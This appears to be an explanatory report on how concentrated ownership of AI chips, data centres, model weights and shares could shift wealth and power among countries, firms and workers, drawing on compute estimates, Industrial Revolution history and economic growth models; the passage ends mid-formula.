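# How unequal ownership of AI could shift wealth and power among countries, companies and people

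## What owning AI means and who owns it now

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Building one takes a very large number of specialised chips running for months in large data centres, which very few companies can afford. Most of those companies are American, and most of the rest are Chinese. Nearly everyone else, including most governments, rents AI from these companies, runs a model that someone else has chosen to publish, or goes without.

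Economists have long asked what happens to people who own no land or no machines. AI raises the question again because it may come to do much of the work that people now sell. The worry is that whoever owns AI will collect most of the income from it, then use that income or the AI itself to gain power over everyone who owns none. An owner here means a person, company or state with a legal claim on AI's income or the power to decide who uses it. A non-owner has neither. Customers who pay for a subscription are non-owners too. They have only access, which is permission to use a system, and the system's owner or a government can withdraw that permission.

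### Four things to own

"Owning AI" is loose talk, since there are at least four different things to own, and different people hold them.

When chips run short, the companies that design and make them choose which customers to supply and at what price. Someone who pays for a chatbot has no such control. Ownership of chip design and manufacturing is extremely concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute, chips designed by the American company Nvidia account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, the specialised hardware that trains and runs AI systems. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it. Governments count as owners too, in the sense that they can decide who gets to use the chips. The US government can block foreigners from getting chips it never bought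 by using export controls, which require a licence to supply them with certain goods or technologies.

The owner of a data centre chooses its tenants, can refuse to renew a lease, and can reserve capacity for its own models. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that draws on chip sales, customs records and satellite images. Companies that own some of the world's best models often depend on other companies' data centres. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, a data centre that Epoch AI lists as owned by SpaceXAI.

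Companies that own data centres and rent out computing power can also depend on others. In November 2026 Nvidia told manufacturers including Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with a new American rule. The rule gives cloud providers 90 days to obtain licences showing that no restricted customers use their machines. Banks withheld about $500 million of credit from a Singapore cloud firm that had planned to lease chips to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. These details come from seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), a digest of a Financial Times story. If this account is right, owning a data centre was worth much less to the Singapore firm once the American government changed the terms on which it could get chips.

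Model weights are the numbers set during training, and they are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The owner can copy it, retrain it, add or remove its safeguards, keep a stronger version in-house for months, and use it to help build the next one. A paying user sends in text and gets text back, on terms the owner can change. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index of model capabilities in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. That puts three companies, all of them American, at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given time. Open-weight models are a large exception to owners' control of weights. Anyone can download and run their files, and once thousands of people have copies, nobody can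 realistically take them back.

Shares in AI companies give their holders a claim on future profits and usually a vote, neither of which customers get. Richer households hold far more shares than poorer ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue isn't profit, though, and the value of shares in a company that spends more than it earns depends more on future profits than on current income.

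### Compute by country

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. The American share is growing and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. Epoch can make these estimates because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records of exports cover most of them. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but its chips are less powerful on average, partly because of export controls.

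These figures track where chips went, which is not quite the same as who owns them. A company based in one country may build data centres in another, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, regardless of location. China looks even weaker by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies.

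That 5% leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of all China's compute. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds the chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in other countries and arrives at almost half. The range for smuggling is very wide, as one would expect. But if the median is close to right, China, the country in second place, relies heavily on hardware that better enforcement of American rules could stop it from getting.

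In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the compute at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, without access to the site. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat those units could remove, and inferred that the computers inside could draw 286 megawatts across four buildings. Three of the buildings appeared to be running, based on signs such as blurred fans and a plume of water vapour. They then used Huawei's chip sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and installation, to guess which chips the buildings held. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, plus 8,000 of an older model.

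Horinger's computing capacity is estimated at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even if the Colossus 2 figure is exact, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%, but Horinger is much smaller throughout that range.

China's overall position is stronger than the 7% figure suggests. The national totals differ by a factor of about seven, while the two sites differ by a factor of fourteen, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparing the largest sites matters mainly because a big single site makes it easier to train a big model. China's prospects for catching up still look poor. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will grow to only 141,000 H100-equivalents by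 early 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's chips will provide roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei's. Epoch AI expects that ratio could rise to about 100 to 1 by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

### How far open-weight models trail

For the models themselves, the gap between open-weight and proprietary is surprisingly small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each major open-weight model's score on a common index of benchmarks and found the first day on which a publicly sold proprietary model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

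On the day of release, the lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. The lag shows no clear trend, and open-weight developers have stayed two to six months behind.

The true gap may be larger, because Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag also depends on the skill. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier in hacking and cyberdefence, where an advantage turns into power most directly. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could slip to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice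 of training one model on another's output.

Even a nine-month gap is small compared with the gap in hardware, plausibly because ideas and files spread more easily than chips. Techniques leak out through papers, staff and the outputs of rival models, and a finished set of weights costs almost nothing to copy. A data centre costs billions and needs a supply of chips that one government can cut off. The need for hardware also limits how much a free model can help a country that owns none, because a model of this size runs on a rack of expensive chips that someone else owns.

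### Power, and two ways of losing it

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. That definition is good enough for this report, which deals with three kinds of power. Economic power works through things others need, such as money, jobs, goods or chips. Political power is influence over decisions that bind everyone, such as those about laws, taxes, elections and who holds office. Military power is the ability to destroy or seize things by force, or to deter others by threatening to.

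People who argue about whether non-owners will "lose out" frequently mean different things by it, and two lines of arithmetic separate them.

- Relative loss: a non-owner's income rises from 50 to 100 while an owner's rises from 50 to 300, so the non-owner's share falls from 50% to 25%.
- Absolute loss: a non-owner's income falls from 50 to 40, whatever happens to the owner's.

If a non-owner's resources grow from 50 to 100 while an owner's grow from 50 to 300, the non-owner can afford much more food, medicine and heating. Most optimists about AI and living standards expect this kind of outcome, and they may well be right. But much of power depends on having more than others. When the two bid for the same land, chips or senator's attention, the non-owner will lose auctions it once had an even chance of winning. A country could therefore grow richer every year and still lose influence.

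It is hard to measure how AI shifts power among groups such as AI companies, governments and the public. One proposed measure, the AI Power Disparity Index, would break a power relation into the resources one side holds, how it uses them on the other side, which of the other side's actions it can affect, and how likely the other side is to give way. It would also include what one side gives up to exert the influence and what the other gives up by refusing it. In the Singapore case, the resource would be control over chips, the means would be a licence requirement, and the affected action would be the choice of tenants. The likelihood of giving way would evidently be fairly high.

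This is a useful way of thinking, but the index does not exist yet. Its designers worked out the theory and proposed that a panel of experts and affected groups choose the indicators and decide how to combine them. Any single score would depend heavily on the weights the panel chose. The design also covers only power that somebody exercises. A country whose hospitals all ran on one foreign company's AI would not register as dependent until the company or its government used the power this gave them.

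### How experts rate the risk

For now, surveys are the closest thing to a measurement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. For each one they claimed to know about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and then assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

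One of the 24 risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". With no new efforts, it got an average severity of 3.47 out of 5 and an 18% chance of catastrophe (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%). It ranked fourth on severity, but the top five all scored between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means very little. With pragmatic efforts, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 11%, and only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues also asked the whole panel, whatever their specialism, for their three biggest worries, and 23.5% named power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. The panel agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. Across most of the 24 risks, it considered the companies that supply compute and data the least vulnerable group.

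The 18% figure deserves little weight. The survey's definition of "catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss above $100 billion, which is a low threshold for an industry whose yearly capital spending is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI. An expert could have reached 18% without imagining anything like the end of democracy, which the scale also counted as catastrophic. The panellists were specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey probably worry more than those who don't. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that experts disagreed sharply about power centralisation in particular, since there is no historical frequency on which to base an estimate. Also, 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, so the countries with the least AI were poorly represented.

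Another difficulty is that the survey's category covers power gathering in the hands of groups "with access to or ownership of powerful AI systems", so it doesn't separate access from ownership, the distinction at issue here. It also combines concentrated power with unfairly shared benefits, although either could happen without the other. The survey is decent evidence that specialists take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show which of these possibilities they believe in.

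### The argument in four steps

Taken apart, the story has four steps.

1. Ownership brings gains that access does not.
2. The owners' lead lasts.
3. Non-owners lack substitutes and bargaining power.
4. Owners can turn wealth or capability into political or military power.

If all four steps hold, non-owners lose influence to owners because of who owns AI. If any step is false, that conclusion fails. Doubts about the steps compound, so a hypothetical reader who is 80% confident in each step, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% confident in the conclusion ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). Refuting the argument would not show that everyone will be fine, because non-owners could still lose influence for other reasons, or lose income without step 4 happening.

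Evidence that customers keep most of the value would count against step 1. Factories could profit from electricity without owning power stations. If competition, including from open-weight models, pushes the price of AI down towards the cost of running it, and firms that rent AI grow about as fast as firms that sell it, then owning AI is worth much less than people think. Anything valuable that owners do not sell, such as their strongest models in the months before release, supports step 1.

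The figures above give conflicting evidence on step 2. The steady lag of a few months in models suggests that owners must keep winning their lead afresh, but the rise in the American share of new compute from 72% to 78% suggests that the lead compounds. How much a lag matters depends on the speed of progress. When capabilities improve slowly, a rival three months behind has nearly the same product. If AI begins to speed up AI research a great deal, most of the progress that matters could happen within three months. A constant lag in months would therefore not settle the question. A better test is whether the follower loses customers, contracts or security by being behind.

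Step 3 fails for any non-owner who holds something that owners can't easily do without, such as electricity, land, minerals, a large market or skilled workers. Taiwan, for example, has no frontier model, but everyone who has one needs its factories. Evidence that renters who lost access could easily switch to another supplier would also count against this step. Individuals have so far bargained mostly with their work and their cooperation. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is spread as widely as it is today because economies and states need human labour, thought and consent, and that as AI replaces these, strikes, boycotts and votes may lose force. Steady wages and successful strikes in industries that use a lot of AI would be evidence that this has not begun.

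Evidence against step 4 would include rich owners trying and failing to get their way, such as an AI company that spends heavily on an election and loses, or a state with a huge lead in compute that gains nothing from it in a military confrontation. Nvidia's halt in south-east Asia counts against step 4 for companies but supports it for countries. By seldon.report's figures, $104 billion of Nvidia's 2025 revenue passed through its Singapore subsidiary, yet its own government still imposed a rule that got in the way of its sales in the region. The United States, however, used its hold over chips to decide what businesses in four other countries could buy and whom they could serve.

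## Britain's industrial lead and the countries and workers without machines

Britain once restricted who could have its best machines, as the United States does now. It forbade skilled workers to emigrate until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. From the 1760s, British firms began to make cloth, iron and other goods with machines instead of hand tools, a change that later writers called the Industrial Revolution. Incomes in western Europe pulled far ahead of those in Asia. Frankema (2024), in *From the Great Divergence to South–South Divergence*, explains that the term Great Divergence originally meant the gap between western Europe and east Asia in income per head and in industrial and technological capacity. Historians now use it for India too.

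Countries such as India and China had few of the new machines and fell behind for more than a century. British workers ran machines that belonged to their employers, and their pay took decades to rise much.

### Shares of world manufacturing

Most accounts start from figures that the economic historian Paul Bairoch published in 1982. He counted handmade as well as factory goods, which is why India and China are so far ahead of Britain in 1750. The shares below appear in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, and the figures per head in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*. For output per head, Britain in 1900 equals 100.

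| | Share of world manufacturing, 1750 (%) | 1800 | 1860 | 1900 | Output per head, 1750 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 10 | 64 | 115 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 23.6 | 4 | 21 | 126 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 13.2 | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Japan | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 6.2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
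| India | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The figures per head suggest an absolute decline, not just a smaller share of fast-growing world output. India made less than a third as much per person in 1913 as in 1750, and China less than half. But these figures are small whole numbers built from patchy records, and the data are "far from perfect", according to the textbook.

### Cloth, colonial rule and steamships

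In the early eighteenth century, India was one of the world's main textile exporters. By the middle of the nineteenth century, it had lost all of its textile export trade and much of its home market, mainly to Britain, according to *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2008). One worker with a spinning machine could make as much yarn as many hand spinners, so British mills could undersell Indian producers even though they paid much higher wages.

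Buyers of cloth gained because competition among mills kept pushing prices down. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) cites an index of Britain's terms of trade, the amount of imports that a given amount of exports will buy. The index fell from 196 in 1801 to 109 in 1840, so Britain had to export about 80% more to pay for the same imports. A good part of the gain from the machines therefore went to foreigners who owned none of them, which counts against the idea that only owners gain from a new technology. Cheaper cloth did not help Indian weavers, though, because the savings went to their former customers.

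Colonial rule kept India from restricting imports, the usual way to protect an industry from foreign competition. Britain had banned printed Indian cottons in the early eighteenth century, when its own cotton industry was young. The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, took over tax collection in Bengal in 1765, and the British officials who later governed India let in Lancashire cloth at low duties or none. From 1896 they also taxed the cloth that Indian mills produced.

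Britain used steam-powered force to open markets it did not govern. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, iron steamers such as the *Nemesis* towed British sailing warships up Chinese rivers against wind and current. China lost, opened five ports and accepted a low fixed tariff. By Bairoch's figures, China produced a third of the world's manufactures in 1800 and a fifth in 1860, so it was probably still making at least as much as Britain during the war. Britain won because of particular ships and guns, and total output mattered much less. If AI works the same way, a lead in one military use could matter more than a lead in revenue. But British force did not depend on steam alone, since the East India Company had conquered Bengal with muskets and sailing ships long before steam gunboats existed.

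### How much of India's decline the machines caused

Clingingsmith and Williamson date the worst of India's deindustrialisation to between about 1750 and 1860, a period that began before British factories produced much. They weigh British competition against two local causes, the break-up of the Mughal Empire and more frequent drought. Drought can hurt weavers indirectly by raising grain prices. Weavers then need higher wages to eat, which makes their cloth more expensive abroad. By Bairoch's figures, about a fifth of the fall in India's share of world manufacturing output came before 1800, and about half came between 1800 and 1860, when India was importing large amounts of British factory cloth.

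Indian incomes began to fall even earlier. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, estimate that India's output per head declined through the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and levelled off in the nineteenth. It was over 60% of Britain's in 1600 and under 15% in 1871, by their estimates. The timing for China looks similar. Leslie (2025), in *Reasons for the Great Divergence between European and Asian Economic Growth*, cites recent estimates that China's gap with the richest parts of Europe began in about 1700.

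If these estimates are right, India's income fell mostly before the factory age. During the factory age, it fell only relative to Britain's, which grew while India's did not. Industry did worse than income as a whole, and Broadberry and colleagues find that Indian industrial output fell slightly in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. So machines probably widened an income gap that already existed. They also ruined many spinners and weavers, but a national average can hide such losses when many other households pay less for cloth.

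### How Germany, the United States and Japan caught up

Britain's lead over other self-governing countries did not last. The United States had passed Britain in total manufacturing by 1900 and in output per head by 1913. German output per head rose more than fivefold between 1860 and 1913.

These countries began by copying. Samuel Slater learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 despite the ban, and rebuilt the machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory. German firms bought or smuggled British machines and hired British mechanics. After 1868 Japan's new government brought in foreign engineers and teachers, including Henry Dyer, a Scot who ran an engineering college in Tokyo. The United States and later Germany put tariffs on imported manufactures, which let new factories sell at home before they could match British prices. Schooling also helped, because workers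 and managers who could read and calculate could run and repair their employers' machines. Germany went further and trained engineers and chemists in technical colleges.

Tariffs were perhaps the least essential of these. Treaties with Western powers held Japan's tariffs to about 5% for decades, much as they did China's, but Japan still industrialised. Unlike India, Japan had its own government, which could tax, borrow, build schools and choose what to buy. China also had its own government, but rebellions and lost wars had badly weakened it. Having machines wasn't enough either, since Indian investors opened steam-powered cotton mills in Bombay from the 1850s without the rest of the country industrialising.

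Japan had not caught up economically by 1900, when it had 2.4% of world manufacturing and Russia had 8.8%, but it still beat Russia in the war of 1904–05. Anyone predicting the winner from manufacturing totals would have been wrong, as in the Opium War.

Most other countries waited much longer. The economist Bénétrix and colleagues found that manufacturing tended to grow faster in less industrialised countries than in more industrialised ones between 1920 and 1990. This tendency was strongest in 1950–73, when many governments were keeping out imports to build industries at home. Many former colonies were independent by then, which fits the idea that self-government mattered, although the catching up started well before most colonies had it.

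### Engels' pause

Even in Britain, workers gained little from the machines for a long time. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners, and the economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

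Allen's explanation is that capital was scarce and workers could not provide it. New techniques let each worker produce more, but only with a machine, a building to house it and, in fast-growing towns, somewhere for the worker to live. Firms could not easily substitute labour for capital, or capital for labour. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.2, so a 10% change in their relative price would shift the mix that firms used by only about 2%. Faster technical progress therefore raised the demand for capital, and its owners could charge more for it. The rate of profit rose from about 10% a year to over 20%.

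The profits then paid for the machines. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so all investment came from capitalists and landowners. Allen estimated the relationship as

$$\frac{I}{Y} = 0.196\,\phi_K + 0.138\,\phi_T$$

where $I/Y$ is the fraction of national income invested, $\phi_K$ is capital's share of income and $\phi_T$ is the landowners' share. With capital and land each getting about 20%, as in the late eighteenth century, the formula gives investment of 6.7% of income. With capital at 40% and land at 10%, as in the middle of the nineteenth, it gives 9.2%. Eventually there was enough capital to go with the new techniques, its scarcity eased, and wages began to rise with productivity.

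Allen fitted the production side of the model only to the shares of income in 1770 and 1860, so the model's roughly correct timing for the years in between is some evidence in its favour. When Allen reran it without Britain's population growth, the pause in wage growth disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many extra workers. But population growth can't be the whole explanation, because the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages did rise.

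The wage data have drawn heavy criticism. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen estimates, which would make workers the main winners. Allen replies that Clark's price index is better than the older one in some respects and worse in others, and that it still shows a pause in wage growth, though a milder one.

Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, criticize the common method of estimating annual income by multiplying a day's pay by an assumed 250 working days. They collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year, added the value of board and lodging, and concluded that the working year had grown to well over 300 days by the Industrial Revolution. Earlier estimates would then understate what workers earned in a year. However, some of this extra income is pay for lost free time, so Engels might not have counted it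 as a gain. The objection also applies less to Allen's figures than it seems to because, as Crafts notes, the series behind them measures earnings, not daily rates.

Crafts himself raises the most damaging objection. Using newer estimates of output and Allen's wage series, he finds that output per worker rose by 43.9% between 1770 and 1840 and real earnings by 27.1%. Over Allen's dates, 1780 to 1840, his figures give increases of roughly 38% and 21%, compared with Allen's 46% and 12%. Wages still lagged, but by much less than Allen found, and most of the gap had closed by 1850.

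Crafts also denies that capital gained at labour's expense. How much wages rose depends on which prices they are measured against. Workers care about the prices of food, rent and clothes, while employers care about the prices of what they sell, and the prices of British manufactures such as cotton cloth were falling. Measured against the prices of everything Britain produced, wages rose by 39.8% between 1770 and 1840, almost as fast as output per worker. Labour's share of national income was therefore 61.0% in 1770 and 59.2% in 1840, with a dip in between. Profits grew from 17.2% of income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but nearly all of that increase came out of landowners' rents.

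Crafts looks right on this point. In Allen's 2009 figures, labour's share of income falls to 44% by 1860, far below the other estimates, but his later work puts it at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. The newer data still support slow growth in living standards, but probably not a great transfer of income from workers to factory owners.

Steam engines cannot have caused much of the pause. Crafts estimates that they added only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Their contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year in 1850–70, nearly a century after James Watt's patent, and wages were rising by then. But threshing machines had cost many farm labourers their winter earnings, and labourers rose against the machines in the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32.

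### Testing the analogy with AI

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has applied this history to AI in two reports. *The Next Great Divergence*, published in December 2025, warns that AI could start a new rise in inequality between countries. A 2026 summary with the same title says that there was "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800 and that the steam engine and mechanised production then created one. The estimates for India and China contradict the claim about 1800, but they strengthen the comparison with AI, because UNDP's main argument is that AI is arriving in a world that is already very unequal and will widen the gaps.

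UNDP describes a capability gap and a vulnerability gap. Rich countries have the electricity, internet connections and skills to benefit from AI, while about a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline and fewer than one in five rural residents there can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. Poorer countries also have less money to help people whose jobs disappear. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025) adds that weak regulators may come to depend on foreign systems they cannot audit.

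This argument is mostly about using AI, and history partly supports it. Schellekens cites research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who distinguish how long a technology takes to reach a country from how much people there use it once it arrives. Over the past two centuries the delays have shrunk, but the gaps in use have widened, as with the mills of Bombay. AI has arrived faster than looms did. According to UNDP, it reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But only about 5% of people use it in many poor countries, compared with two-thirds in some rich ones.

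UNDP's summary seriously errs in leaving out colonial rule. India struggled partly because Britain set its tariffs. Most governments without AI can now set their own tariffs, and can hire and teach whom they like, so legally they look more like Japan in 1870 than colonial India. That position suits UNDP's proposals, which are to teach skills first and to pool money with neighbours to own some compute and models jointly.

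In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers makes the same comparison from the perspective of the country that owns the technology. It asks whether AI will bring a second divergence and presents American "dominance" as the goal. The Council notes that American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion in China. But it also cites a Microsoft finding that the best models of seven countries are within 11 months of one another; Britain's rivals needed decades to get that close.

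People got around the British bans mostly because the valuable thing was knowledge, which Slater could carry abroad in his head. AI models spread about as easily as that knowledge did, but chip factories do not. American controls on chips should therefore work better than the British bans did, even with some smuggling.

The Council is fairly optimistic about jobs. It observes that steam power, electricity and computers all eventually led to more employment and higher earnings, and it cites Jevons' paradox, in which people use more of something after learning to use it more efficiently. For AI to raise employment this way, it must make workers more productive, prices must fall, and demand must then grow faster than the labour needed per unit shrinks. The Council gives the example of radiologists, whose employment is now historically high even though people once expected AI to take over their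 work.

Handloom weavers met all three conditions for a while. Machine spinning made yarn cheap, demand for cloth soared, and the number of weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, according to figures Crafts collects. Their weekly pay rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. After power looms spread, pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 weavers were left by 1850. Someone who started weaving at 20 in 1805 was 45 in 1830. Radiologists may fare better, but high employment today is consistent with either outcome.

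Britain as a whole coped because other work appeared, much of it in the lower middle class, whose share of families grew from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. The Council of Economic Advisers concedes that AI could be an exception if it learns to work as independently as people do, or if it raises productivity without creating new demand for labour. However, its analysis excludes AI that can do every human task, so its optimism applies only to AI that leaves people some work. In Allen's account, wages finally rose because every new machine needed somebody to run it, and AI that runs itself would remove that reason.

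## What happens to people who own no AI when it does most of the work

Economists study this question with production functions, formulas that give an economy's output for any amounts of its inputs. The simplest is $Y = F(K, L)$, where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital such as buildings, tools and chips, and $L$ is labour. Economists usually assume that doubling both inputs doubles output, and that competition makes firms pay for each unit of an input the amount that one more unit would add to output. All income then goes to workers or to the owners of capital. How the split changes as capital grows depends on how easily capital can do the work of people.

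### Why wages can rise while labour's share falls

Economists measure how easily firms can swap capital for labour by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which Allen put at only about 0.2 for industrial Britain. When $\sigma$ is below 1, economists call capital and labour gross complements. One tailor has little use for a second sewing machine, so extra machines get cheap and tailors get expensive. When $\sigma$ is above 1 they are gross substitutes, and extra capital stays useful even without extra workers. At exactly 1, the shares never change, which the original Solow growth model assumed, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains. If $\sigma$ is constant, then

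$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = c\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

where $c$ is a fixed number. Suppose an economy earns 100, of which 60 is wages, and its capital then quadruples while the number of workers stays the same.

| $\sigma$ | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 143 | 122 | 86% |
| 1 | 174 | 104 | 60% |
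| 2 | 196 | 84 | 43% |
| Unlimited | 220 | 60 | 27% |

With $\sigma$ at 2, labour's share falls sharply, but wages still rise by 40%. If capital kept growing, the share would approach zero for any $\sigma$ above 1, but a shrinking share of a fast-growing total can still be a good income. By itself, a labour share heading for zero implies only a relative loss for workers, although people often take it to mean that workers will starve.

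More capital never lowers wages in this simple economy. To get a fall, the model needs a third input, such as ordinary buildings and equipment, that people and AI both have to use. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has that structure. Ordinary capital works with a bundle, $Z$, of labour and AI, and $\sigma$ now measures how easily AI replaces labour within the bundle. If the amounts of labour and ordinary capital stay fixed, the wage $w$ moves as

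$$w \propto Z^{\,1/\sigma - \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is ordinary capital's share of income. More AI makes people scarcer within the bundle, which pushes wages up, and the $1/\sigma$ term captures this. More AI also spreads the ordinary capital more thinly, which pushes wages down, and the $\alpha$ term captures that. With $\alpha$ at about 0.33, wages fall only if $\sigma$ exceeds about 3.03, whereas labour's share falls as soon as $\sigma$ exceeds 1. Anywhere between those values, workers get richer and lose ground at the same time.

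### When AI can do every job

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) consider the extreme case in which a unit of AI can replace a worker in any task. Their production function, $Y = F(K, H + M)$, therefore adds human labour, $H$, and machine labour, $M$, together as a single input.

Suppose ordinary capital receives a third of income at every stage, and that machines equal to the whole human workforce arrive before anyone has built more ordinary capital. Output rises from 100 to 159. Human pay falls from 67 to 53, the income of ordinary capital rises from 33 to 53, and the owners of the new machines get the other 53. The economy has grown by more than half and its workers are a fifth poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz prove a general version of this for a small addition of machine labour:

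$$(H+M)\,F_{LL} + K\,F_{KL} = 0$$

The first term is what existing labour loses as labour becomes more plentiful, and the second is what the owners of capital gain. The two cancel exactly, so this part of the change is a pure transfer from labour to the owners of capital. The new machine's owner also receives whatever it earns.

Investors will then probably build more ordinary capital, because its returns are now so high. Once they have doubled it, output is 200 and human pay is back at 67, which is now a third of income instead of two-thirds. If this happens many times, labour's share of income approaches zero while pay stays at 67. Korinek and Stiglitz think this outcome "would not be too bad for workers" if workers care only about their absolute income.

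The recovery may take decades, though. In work by Berg and colleagues, the stock of ordinary capital needs that long to catch up after a big labour-saving advance. That would be too late to help a 50-year-old, as it was for the handloom weavers.

Wages fall permanently when something that nobody can make more of, such as land, is scarce. As machines multiply, their owners bid up the price of land, real wages fall, and landowners end up with all the gains. Workers can also lose as tenants. Korinek and Stiglitz describe rich owners taking the homes near the centre of a city while workers move to the edge and spend their time commuting. They argue that, in principle, a government could easily remedy this by taxing landowners' gains and compensating everyone who lost. The tax would not shrink the economy, because it does not reduce the amount of land.

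### How automation can raise returns to wealth for good

Wages recover in that long run only if savers keep paying for new capital without asking for a higher return. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, drop this assumption. In their model, people build up fortunes and sometimes lose them, for example by dying without heirs they care about or by putting everything into a project that fails. Other people have to replace that wealth out of their wages, starting from nothing, and they will save fast enough only if saving pays well. The long-run return to wealth is

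$$r = \rho + p\,\gamma\,\alpha_{net}$$

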